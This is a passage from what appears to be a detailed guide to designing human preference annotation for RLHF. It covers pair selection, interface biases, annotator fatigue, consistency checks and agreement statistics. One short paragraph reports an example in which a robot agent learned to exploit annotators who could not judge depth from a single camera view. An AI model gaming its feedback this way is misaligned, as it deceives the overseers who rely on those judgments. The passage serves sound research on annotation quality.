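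*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proposes choosing the pairs whose labels should most improve the final policy. The method generates a large pool of outputs, estimates which comparisons would give the most precise estimates of the parameters that matter for the policy, and sends those comparisons to annotators in one batch. It needed fewer labels than common alternatives in simulations, on film reviews and on Anthropic's dialogue data. The theory assumes that annotators answer exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, which rules out order bias and fatigue.

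*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active selection with random selection of pairs, using AI judges in place of annotators. Active selection did not consistently improve how often the trained model beat its starting point, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help with one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When that model was trained to be harmless, random selection lowered its scores on general ability tests by about 10 to 12 points on average under two of the judges, because some runs collapsed, while active selection left the scores almost unchanged.

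This result doesn't settle whether near-ties are worth selecting, because Oh and colleagues chose prompts on which the model's replies were least predictable, then pairs with the widest gap in implied reward. *CoAct* (2026) describes a similar two-step method, also credited to Muldrew and colleagues, that instead picks the pairs whose winner is least certain. Oh and colleagues tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters. The extra computing time would matter less if each label cost a dollar or more.

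*Skywork-Reward-V2* selects pairs based on the reward model's mistakes. For each trusted human label that the reward model gets wrong, the method retrieves up to eight similar pairs for AI judges to label. It retrieves only one if the reward model gives the right answer a probability of 90%. This can find errors that the reward model makes with high confidence, which a search for near-ties would miss, but it requires a set of trusted labels first.

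Random pairs are a reasonable default. A project that tries active selection should still choose some pairs at random, to check whether the actively selected pairs help more than the random ones.

### Order, length and appearance

Annotators may favour the first or last option they see. If the newer model's reply always appeared on the left, a habit of clicking left would look like a preference for that model. Randomising the positions cancels out this bias on average, but the habit still adds noise, because an annotator who clicks left on every near-tie gives no information about those pairs.

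Length is harder to deal with because a longer reply may really be better. Lambert also warns of formatting habits and of "prefix bias", in which the beginning of a reply influences the choice too much. Designers can detect and reduce length and formatting biases in training more easily than a taste for flattery, which they may not think to mention in their instructions. Showing replies as users will see them helps, since a table that displays properly is more appealing than the raw symbols that produce it.

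Reply speed may also affect people's judgments. Lambert notes that users can think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast. The screen should show both replies at the same time unless speed is part of what the study measures.

A screen can also leave out information that annotators need. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an OpenAI example in which annotators could not judge depth in a two-dimensional video of a robot. The agent can learn to exploit this, because it is rewarded for anything that looks right from the camera's position. Adding a second camera angle would help more than giving annotators further instructions.

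### Guidance and tools on the screen

An annotator with a search engine could find that the tenant's letter gives the wrong deadline. *Skywork-Reward-V2* tested how much such help improves a reward model. The researchers started with a model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks, then had annotators check more preference data under three conditions.

| What annotators had | Average benchmark score afterwards | Gain |
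|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two replies | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Added notes on the task, the qualities to look for and how to judge that item | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, including search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Language models wrote the notes in the second condition. Under the full protocol, annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have an AI run any code they were judging. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves.

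The scores measure how often the reward model picked the right output on benchmarks. They don't directly measure the accuracy of the labels or the quality of a policy trained with the reward model. The benchmarks include mathematics, coding and factual questions, where tools are especially useful, so the gain might be smaller for jokes or stories.

The same annotators worked in all three conditions, on different sets of items with a similar mix of tasks. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 could therefore be due to differences between the items, and the gain of 1.1 is only modest evidence for the notes. Item differences are much less likely to explain the 3.2 points, though that figure comes from just the first of the project's eight rounds.

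With AI assistants available, annotators may pass on the AI's opinion. That probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because filtering the data with language models alone raised the score by only 0.1 in a related test. But the tools change what the labels mean, so the choice depends on the project's goal. There is good reason to provide the tools if the goal is correct answers, but a project studying what people like should follow NVIDIA's practice of banning language models.

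### Overall choice or detailed scores first

Answering detailed questions first can influence an annotator's overall choice. An annotator who has just rated two letters for accuracy is more likely to base the choice on accuracy. Anand and colleagues therefore asked listeners for their overall preference and locked it before showing six detailed questions, such as which voice was more expressive. They wanted to capture listeners' immediate judgment and keep them from rationalising it afterwards.

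Locking the overall choice stops annotators from revising it after they answer the detailed questions, but they can still adjust those answers to fit the choice. A program given only the six detailed answers correctly predicted the overall preference 86% of the time in languages it had not trained on. The six qualities may explain what listeners like, or listeners may have given the voice they preferred good marks for everything.

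NVIDIA used the opposite order for HelpSteer2-Preference, with annotators rating the responses before comparing them. That order suits tasks where annotators should check specific points before deciding, such as whether a legal deadline is right. Asking for the overall choice first is better for learning about first impressions, though neither project tested both orders.

### Two ways to judge a clip

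In robotics and games, a simple question such as "Which path do you prefer?" can have two meanings. Suppose a delivery van is six moves from its destination. It loses 1 point for each move, and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for arriving. In clip A, the van drives three moves towards the destination. In clip B, it drives three moves away and picks up the only two coins.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
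| Reward during the clip | −3 | −1 |
| Best possible reward after the clip | 47 | 41 |
| Best possible final total | 44 | 40 |
| Loss compared with the best course from the start (44) | 0 | 4 |

Someone who judges by the reward so far, which researchers call the partial return, prefers B. Someone who judges by *regret*, the loss in the last row, prefers A. The algorithm puts one of these differences into the Bradley-Terry formula:

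partial return: d = reward in A − reward in B = −2, so P(A preferred) = 12%

regret: d = regret of B − regret of A = 4, so P(A preferred) = 98%

Most algorithms assume that annotators judge by partial return. If annotators judge by regret, the reward model may learn the wrong values for moves and coins. Researchers usually respond by looking for a formula that describes people better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to bring people's answers closer to the formula the algorithm already assumes.

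They taught participants the rules and point values of a van game like the one above, then asked each to compare 35 to 50 pairs of short clips. They tested three interventions:

- Showing the figures: the screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret, but nobody told participants to use it.
- Training: participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised choosing by it with feedback, and then judged clips without seeing any figures.
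- Changing the question: the neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

One follow-up trained people on the van game and tested them on a space game with different point values. The other changed the question in a van game with tunnels that led to random places. Because a good decision could turn out badly by chance, this version tested both regret and change in expected return, a rule that also counts the luck of where the van ends up.

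| Intervention | Target rule | Participants (intervention / control) | Choices that fit the rule (control → intervention) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figures | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Yes |
| Showing the figures | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Yes |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Yes |
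| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | No |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Yes |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | No |
| Changing the question, with random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | No |
| Changing the question, with random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | No |

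Showing people the figures had a large effect, but it is only a proof of concept, because in a real project nobody knows the reward needed to calculate them in advance. Training also moved people's choices strongly towards partial return. It moved them less towards regret, partly because people already leaned that way. In every control group that faced both rules, more choices fitted regret than partial return.

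Changing the question takes the least effort of the interventions, but its effect is the hardest to predict. In the game with tunnels, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to shift answers towards change in expected return. A separate test of how well each rule predicted the answers found a significant shift towards regret instead.

The groups in the training and question experiments were small. The statistical tests also treated each choice or pair of clips as a separate observation, although each person supplied about 50, so the results are less certain than they appear. The researchers also replaced many participants who misunderstood the game or failed an attention check. In the training experiment they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

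The researchers then trained reward models on the answers and tested how often agents following them played nearly perfectly. Most interventions made near-perfect play more frequent, including regret training before the space game, which had not visibly changed people's choices. Partial-return training in the original game was an exception and gave poor results, apparently because of the choice of clips. If two clips both last three moves, adding a point to the value of every move adds three points to each clip and leaves the comparison unchanged, so such pairs can't determine whether driving around is good or bad. Pairs in which one clip ends early solve this problem, and adding 50 simulated comparisons of that kind improved the results.

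### Does this put answers in people's mouths?

An annotator trained to give the answer that the algorithm expects may no longer be expressing a preference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people turn their values into a choice, not the values themselves. In the van game, a coin is worth the same whether someone judges by partial return or by regret. They also reject the explanation that participants had merely learned the point values better. Participants had to pass a test on the game, and each intervention in the main experiments made answers fit its own target rule best. Better knowledge of the points should have improved the fit to both rules.

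This is a good defence of the experiment, where the researchers had assigned the values and could check whether the reward model recovered them, but it is weaker for a real project. Participants trained on partial return rated how often they agreed with the rule at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret. Some people were evidently following a rule they didn't agree with.

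Teaching annotators a rule, like giving them detailed guidelines, makes sense if they stand in for the designers, but it may hide what people themselves value. For example, a patient might judge a medical assistant by its decisions, but the data would miss that judgment if annotators were told to consider only immediate outcomes.

Every wording of a question favours some reading of it, so some influence is unavoidable. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite research by Treiman and colleagues showing that people sometimes override their own judgment when they believe their answers will train an AI. The interventions by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues are most relevant to agents that act over many steps. Most language-model training uses judgments of single replies, for which the two rules largely coincide.

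### Fatigue, learning and the previous item

Kaufmann and colleagues list ways people's answers can go wrong in surveys and labelling tasks. The second and third columns below show how the main ones apply to preference data.

| Effect | How it could appear | A possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to agree | Too many yeses to "Is this reply acceptable?" | Offer "acceptable" and "unacceptable" as equal choices |
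| Favouring the first or last option | One position wins most near-ties | Randomise positions and record them |
| Settling for an easy answer | Long runs of the same button | Look for such runs and for very fast answers |
| Fatigue | Less careful answers late in a session | Shorter sessions, with a different item order for each person |
| Learning | Less reliable answers early on | Practice items that don't enter the data |
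| Contrast with the previous item | An average reply looks good after a terrible one | A different item order for each person |
| Distraction | Inconsistent answers from people working at home | Let people pause without losing pay |

Randomising the order of items stops the same items from always coming last, when annotators are most tired, though it does not remove the fatigue itself. Contrast effects should distort comparisons less than ratings, because a terrible previous item makes both replies in a comparison look better.

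In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had measured response bias or fatigue in RLHF, and later evidence is limited. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) tracked speed and quality over long sessions and reported less decline with its own answer format than with simple comparisons. Each format had only five annotators, so a few unusually tired or careful people could account for the difference.

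Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues blame fatigue for the failure of regret training in the space game. Participants in that group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on a scale where 7 means "very difficult", compared with 1.2 after partial-return training. Both scores are low, so fatigue may not be the main reason. The control group's choices already fitted regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

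Fatigue could also shift preferences in a consistent direction. If tired annotators favour replies that are quick to read, the reward model will learn to favour short replies, which the same annotators might not prefer when rested. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators' mental and emotional state could affect models in this way, and that AI judges could pass the effect on to later models. It acknowledges that the size of any such effect is unknown.

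Designers can't look up a safe session length, but they can check for fatigue by recording how long each answer took and when in the session it came. If items appear in random order, late items are as difficult on average as early ones, so a fall in agreement with other annotators would point to fatigue. Later sessions are more informative than the first, when annotators are still learning the task and their improvement can hide the decline.

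### Weekly batches

Annotators need practice and feedback before the main work begins. The fuzzy-sets study gave each person two hours of training and 100 practice items, then held regular calibration sessions to check that annotators still applied the criteria in the same way. Buyers of large amounts of preference data include time for practice and feedback in the schedule. The table adds preparations and warning signs to the typical six-week contract Lambert describes.

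| Stage | What happens | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first delivery | Buyer and supplier agree on detailed instructions; the buyer prepares its training and tests; mathematics and coding experts need booking weeks ahead | The buyer can't yet train on a sample of the data |
| Early weeks | Both sides clarify the task, and the buyer discards the most data | The same mistakes return after feedback |
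| Weeks 4 and 5 | The buyer hopes to see the model improve | Agreement looks good, but the model's test results don't change |
| Final week | Deliveries finish, and analysis continues afterwards | Annotators are still judging outputs from a model that the buyer no longer trusts |

Buyers often can't postpone a delivery, because suppliers plan their workforces weeks or months ahead. A buyer that isn't ready to train on each batch can't give the supplier useful feedback, and the data become outdated as the model changes. Lambert thinks buyers probably spend millions of dollars on data that never contribute to a final model.

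Some problems show up in the first batch, before any reward model is trained. If positions are random, the left-hand reply should win about half the time. In a batch of 2,000 comparisons, chance would rarely move that share by more than about 2 percentage points, so 55% would suggest a problem with the screen or careless annotators. A preference for longer replies is harder to interpret, but designers can label a sample themselves and check whether the annotators favour length more than the designers do. Designers should also read the items where their labels differ from the annotators', since one misunderstood instruction can affect thousands of labels.

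Weekly deliveries let the buyer update the model that produces the outputs, though annotators will still be judging a version at least several days old. These updates also make progress harder to measure, because a fall in agreement in week 4 could mean either that the annotators have become careless or that the model has improved so much that its replies are harder to tell apart. Including some of the same items in every batch helps to distinguish these causes.

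## Checking whether an annotator's answers are stable

Suppose an annotator prefers the tenant's draft letter on Monday, but on Thursday prefers the advice to see a lawyer. The annotator may have been careless on one of those days, may have learned something about tenancy law in between, or may never have had a preference. Projects use several checks to find unreliable answers, but no single check can tell these explanations apart.

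### What each check can detect

| Check | How it works | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold item | The designers have fixed the answer in advance | People who guess or misunderstand the task | Unstable answers to items with no obvious answer |
| Attention check | The item tells the annotator which answer to give | People who aren't reading | Lapses between checks |
| Response time | The system records how long each answer takes | Answers faster than anyone could read the text | Careless people who work slowly |
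| Repeated item | The same item returns later | Guesses and changes of mind | A misreading that the annotator repeats |
| Reworded item | The same request returns in different words | Answers that depend on the wording | A misreading that the annotator repeats |
| Swapped order | The same two outputs return in opposite positions | A habit of choosing one side | A misreading that the annotator repeats |
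| Signs of chatbot use | The designers look for pasted or near-identical written reasons | Careless copying | Someone who copies only the chatbot's choice |

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) used the first two checks. They asked 108 people to rate how harmful it would be for an AI to help with each of 150 requests, on a scale from 0 to 100. They also asked participants in three attention checks to give a rating in a certain range, such as 40 to 60, and excluded the eight people who failed any of them. Finally, they added three plainly harmful requests, which received an average rating of 92, and three plainly harmless ones, which averaged 7.

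Three attention checks can identify people who never read the items, but not people whose attention sometimes wanders. Someone who answers one item in ten without reading would still pass all three about 73% of the time.

Response times can supplement these checks, and Kaufmann and colleagues suggest recording mouse and eye movements too. But response times are hard to interpret. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measured the time between submissions and excluded intervals under one minute or over 20 minutes, treating them as skipped texts or breaks. This was precise enough to show a trend, but not to time individual answers. A fast answer may also just mean that the item was easy.

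### Answers from a chatbot

Consistency is weak evidence that a person did the work, because an annotator who pastes every item into a chatbot could pass most of these checks. The chatbot will follow the instruction in an attention check, get obvious gold items right and often give the same answer to a repeated item.

Written reasons provide better clues, such as long explanations that appear within seconds or similar phrases from annotators who don't know each other. Designers can also put the same items to popular chatbots and check whether an annotator agrees with one of them much more than with other people. These signs aren't proof, since a person and a chatbot can independently reach the same view, but they can show whose work needs a closer look.

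Rising agreement between annotators can be another warning sign. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) discusses a milder kind of help, in which people labelling videos start from an AI's draft. Higher agreement may then mean that the draft has removed arbitrary differences, or that people have stopped recording real ones. Higher agreement is ambiguous in the same way when annotators secretly consult the same chatbot.

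### How much consistency to expect

Consistency depends heavily on the task. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one person corrected the grammatical analysis of medieval Latin documents, where the same phrases recur. The annotator's decisions about the same phrase, made weeks or months apart, matched at least 99% of the time. The paper treats this as an upper limit on the annotator's consistency across the whole collection, because repeated phrases are the easiest to label consistently.

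Annotators' repeat answers agree less when the material is ambiguous. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) retested six annotators after five months. The correlation between their old and new scores was 0.79, compared with 0.67 between different people. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) repeated some pairs of texts in reverse order, and every new similarity rating was within one point of the old one. This is a lenient test, since two random ratings on a five-point scale would be that close 52% of the time.

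For comparisons, even a good annotator should sometimes change an answer. If the Bradley-Terry model describes one person's choices, someone who prefers A with probability p will make the same choice twice with this probability:

P(same choice) = p² + (1 − p)²

| Score difference | Chance of preferring the better output | Chance of making the same choice twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
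| 3 | 95% | 91% |

A project that repeats mostly near-ties will therefore make its annotators look unreliable. Repeats are easier to interpret when one output is clearly better.

Annotators may also change their answers because they have improved. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* studied how people's skills developed by having them label the same texts before and after the main work. For example, someone who has learned to notice wrong legal deadlines should change some earlier answers.

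### Missing opinions, improvised opinions and different questions

Survey researchers call an answer from someone who has no opinion a *non-attitude*. The classic examples are the near-random answers people gave Philip Converse to political questions. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Krosnick's later finding that people without an opinion answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the pattern of answers.

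A *constructed preference* is an opinion formed on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind. People may choose one option over another and then give the rejected option a higher number. They also respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", which mean the same thing. Such answers still contain some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a reward model can reasonably learn. The answers become a problem when they vary with something the model shouldn't learn, such as the wording of the question.

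Annotators can also read the same question differently from one another, a problem psychologists call *measurement non-invariance*. For example, one annotator may always take "helpful" to mean "supportive". Repeating the item, swapping the order of the replies or asking which reply "assists the user" better won't reveal this, because these checks compare a person's answers only with their own other answers.

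In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), annotators' disagreements came largely from lasting individual tendencies, not just from ambiguous items. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they understand the criteria. They also suggest testing whether particular items work differently in different groups. Designers could add gold items that distinguish likely readings of the criteria, such as a pair with a warm but useless reply and a blunt one that solves the problem.

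### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in PluriHarms and in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot replies from 1 to 100 (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). They used a program that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences in an annotator's scores.

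| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Average difference | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |
| Median annotator's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

In PRISM, the median annotator's inconsistency rate is nearly three times the overall rate. This can happen when a few consistent people supply most of the pairs. For example, if one person has 2 inconsistent pairs out of 16 and two others each have 1 out of 2, the overall rate is 20% but the median is 50%.

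More likely, the two figures come from different sets of pairs. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues analyse a much larger PRISM set of 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent, close to the median of 56.4%. The average difference of 23.7 points also fits the larger set better. If 547 of the 683 pairs differed by less than 15 points, the other 136 would have to differ by nearly 60 on average to produce that figure. But the 44 of them that the researchers examined closely differed by 35.

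PRISM participants saw up to four replies to their first prompt, and Kirk and colleagues count 42,306 pairs of these competing replies. That is close to the 43,933 pairs in the larger set, so most of the larger set is probably different replies to the same prompt. If so, a 15-point difference usually means that someone liked one reply better, not that they were inconsistent. The 19.9% is the safer estimate for PRISM, and the 56.4% isn't a reliable measure of how often a typical person contradicts themselves.

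### The 44 exact repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical. They assigned each to a category:

| Category | Cases | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | A reply to "Hello" received 10, 50 and 100 from one person |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 |
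| Measurement artifact, such as a misread reply | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt received 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | A reply agreeing with a political statement received 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected these pairs for their large differences, so the cases don't show how common non-attitudes are. Kirk and colleagues also looked at 44 other cases, including ones with small differences, in which one person rated identical replies, mostly from related models. The median difference was 1 point and the average was 5.8. When different people rated the same reply to the same prompt, their ratings differed by 35.4 points on average.

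The repeats may not show changes over time either. After the first turn, PRISM showed two replies from the same model side by side, so identical replies from one model would often have appeared on the same screen. An annotator might have rated one and left the other slider alone. Several of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, which would fit this explanation if the slider started in the middle.

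The categories also depend on the researchers' judgment of whether a topic could plausibly give rise to a preference and whether the reply was clearly good or bad. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. They present this pattern as support for their categories, but it follows largely from how they assigned them. A rating of 10 for a polite greeting could come from a non-attitude, a slip of the mouse or a dislike of chatbots. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe which it was.

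### Were the similar prompts equivalent?

Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the analysis relies on seven pairs of similar prompts. Similar prompts may differ in harmfulness by design, because Li and colleagues asked a language model to write 11 versions of each original request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept up to two.

One of the researchers judged that only three of the seven pairs made the same request in different words, and that in the other four, one prompt should have received a higher rating. For example, one prompt asked how a school records and shares students' grades, and another asked what personal details it keeps. Their average ratings were 28 and 51, as the researcher expected. The 35.7% figure counts every difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent, in either direction. In about 106 of the 240 pairs counted as inconsistent, the difference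 was in the expected direction. Counting those pairs as consistent lowers the rate to about 20%.

The three equivalent pairs are better evidence:

| Subject of both prompts | Average ratings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

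In the most striking case, one person rated one version of the reactor pair 100 and the other 0. However, the group as a whole rated the version about ignoring alarms 15 points higher than the version about maximising power output, so many people may have seen a real difference.

The app pair is more convincing. The average ratings were almost equal, but about 20 of the 90 people rated the two versions very differently. Some may have thought the phrase "without exploiting them" in one version mattered. Even so, this is reasonable evidence that wording can change individual ratings of borderline requests. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey with reworded prompts, but it had only 15 participants.

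### Does filtering change the result?

To find out whether unstable annotators affect the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

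A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. The measure uses no repeated items, so a high ratio can also occur when someone carefully distinguishes mild cases from severe ones. The invented example below assumes each person's random sets have a variance of 1,000.

| Annotator | Ratings of five prompts, from mild to severe | Variance | Ratio |
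|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90, 95, 95, 100, 100 | 14 | 0.01 |
| Discriminating | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 800 | 0.80 |

The strict annotator looks far more consistent, though both might give the same ratings if asked again. Dividing by the annotator's overall variance partly fixes this. Someone who rates all 150 prompts near 95 will have a ratio near 1, because the random sets vary just as little. But someone who gives uniformly high ratings only within certain themes will still look very consistent.

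The main finding is that consistent annotators are stricter. The correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65, and the more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Ratings near the top of the scale have less room to vary, which could explain some of this. It doesn't necessarily explain all of it, since people who rate whole themes near zero would look consistent too. A test with repeated items would avoid the problem.

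The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators and labelled a prompt "harmful" if most of the panel rated it above 50. Panels from the more consistent half of annotators gave the opposite label to panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11 prompts. The paper's headline figure of 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150, although the paper presents it as the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators. Similarly, 13.2 points is the difference between the two halves, and removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

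Reversing even 11.3% of labels would matter if they were used to train a safety filter. But the simulation didn't include a comparison with randomly chosen halves, which would also reverse some labels. Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen mostly borderline prompts, where replacing a few annotators can easily change the majority label.

### Objections, and the missing test

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness does not explain the inconsistent answers, because the inconsistencies remain among people who passed the attention checks and vary with wording and content. This evidence rules out people who never paid attention, but not occasional lapses. If everyone answered one item in ten without reading, 19% of pairs would contain at least one careless answer. For comparison, 16.7% of ratings on the equivalent pairs differed by more than 30 points.

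Another objection is that a more complex statistical model could account for noisy annotators. The researchers reply that missing opinions, improvised opinions and misread questions need different remedies, and that the errors tend towards leniency. The first point is sound, because no formula can recover an opinion that someone doesn't have. The second relies on the inconsistency ratio and is less secure.

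Random errors average out over large datasets, which may be why some developers feel that existing methods work well enough, but averaging would not remove a response to wording that annotators share. Ghafouri and colleagues note that safety training, personalisation and evaluation still use human judgments, though they accept that human feedback may matter less as automatic checks and AI labels spread, as some people expect.

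They also accept that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in other datasets or how much they affect trained models. They haven't shown that filtering or down-weighting inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model. It may not, since removing annotators with poor agreement didn't help in OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries, although an annotator who disagrees with others can still be self-consistent.

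The inconsistency ratio varied more between themes than between people, and age, education, politics and psychological traits hardly predicted it. Removing inconsistent annotators may therefore be the wrong remedy. If many annotators give unstable answers on one theme, the designers should first review that theme's prompts and instructions.

### A repeat set for 10,000 items

Repeating a small share of items adds little to the cost of labeling. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of five annotators who each label 2,000 items at $0.50 per label, which costs $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 labels and $250. At $1 per label, the same repeats would add $500 to a cost of $10,000. In either case, the project could have labeled 500 new items instead.

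They recommend putting at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and preferably showing the repeat in a different session. They also say that 15 to 20 repeats per person are enough to estimate individual consistency reliably, which seems optimistic. The table shows the approximate margin of error for an annotator whose true consistency is 85%, depending on how many people share the project's 500 repeats.

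| Annotators | Repeats per annotator | Margin of error for one annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | ±7 points |
| 25 | 20 | ±16 points |
| 50 | 10 | ±22 points |

With only 20 repeats, a good annotator could easily score 70% by bad luck, so a low score justifies reading that person's work but not dismissing them. The 500 repeats together give a much more precise estimate for the whole collection, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

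Swapping the positions of the two outputs in half of the repeats also checks for order effects without requiring extra annotation. If answers change much more often in the swapped half, position is affecting them. The project could also run the missing test by training one reward model without the least consistent annotator's labels and another without the same number of randomly chosen labels. The random removal shows how much of any difference is due to having less data.

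## Disagreement between annotators: measuring it and deciding what to do with it

Annotators can each answer consistently and still disagree with one another. One may always prefer a draft letter to the landlord, while another always prefers advice to see a lawyer. The right rule for turning such answers into training labels depends on how much annotators disagree and why.

### Measuring agreement

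The table shows invented answers from two annotators who compared the same 100 pairs of replies.

| | Second annotator: A | Second annotator: B | Second annotator: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: A | 30 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| First annotator: B | 10 | 25 | 5 | 40 |
| First annotator: tie | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 45 | 40 | 15 | 100 |

They gave the same answer for 60 pairs and chose opposite replies for 20. For the other 20, only one of them called a tie. The simplest statistic, percent agreement, depends on how the designers treat those ties:

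- Counting only identical answers gives 60 out of 100, or 60%.
- Giving half credit when one person calls a tie gives 70 out of 100, or 70%.
- Dropping every pair with a tie leaves 55 out of 75, or 73%.

An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rule for ties.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

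The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each person uses each answer. Here it is 0.45 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.385. Kappa is then (0.60 − 0.385) / (1 − 0.385), or 0.35, so the annotators achieved about a third of the possible improvement over chance. This version gives a disagreement between "A" and "tie" the same weight as one between "A" and "B". Giving disagreements between "A" and "B" four times the weight raises kappa to 0.41.

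Kappa compares two annotators who judged the same items. *Krippendorff's alpha* works with any number of annotators, even if each judged only some of the items:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Alpha uses everyone's pooled answers to calculate expected disagreement. In the example, alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.618, or 0.35. It matches kappa because one annotator gave each of the three answers as often as the other did.

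Krippendorff treats an alpha of 0.80 as good and 0.67 as the lowest acceptable value. The best of the major preference projects reached only about 0.45 on a rough conversion. But these cutoffs may not suit preference data, because they come from content analysis, in which people sort texts into categories defined in writing. Preference annotators may have to choose between two replies from the same model that are nearly equal in quality.

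Both statistics can also look low when one answer is very common. If two annotators each mark 90 of 100 replies as safe and agree on 86 of the 100, kappa is only 0.22, because chance alone would produce 82% agreement. It helps to publish the full table of answers alongside any single figure.

### Why annotators disagree

The same split between annotators can have different causes, which call for different responses.

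| Source | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Error | One annotator overlooks the wrong deadline in the letter | Outvote or correct the mistake |
| Ambiguous prompt | "Help with my deposit" could be a request for a letter or for an explanation | Clarify the prompt, or reward replies that ask what the user wants |
| Taste | One annotator likes detail and another likes brevity | Record how many people prefer each |
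| Expertise | Only the annotator who knows tenancy law spots the mistake | Give that annotator more weight |
| Values | Annotators disagree on whether an assistant should help to threaten a landlord | Decide whose judgment should count |

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, distinguishes random variation from systematic variation, which is the only kind a model can learn.

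In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for causes of disagreement in two datasets with several annotators per pair. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs and four annotators for each, annotators preferred opposite replies in 39% of pairs, not counting those where every preference was slight. The figure for HelpSteer2 was 24%. They read samples of these conflicts and recorded likely causes, sometimes several for one pair. The replies differed in length or detail in 38% of the MultiPref conflicts and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Unclear prompts appeared in 20% and 22%, and errors in 14% and 24%.

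Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not mistakes. But annotators also agree on many pairs that differ in length, so length may not be what caused the disagreements. The researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, with kappas just under 0.6.

### The same items in two formats

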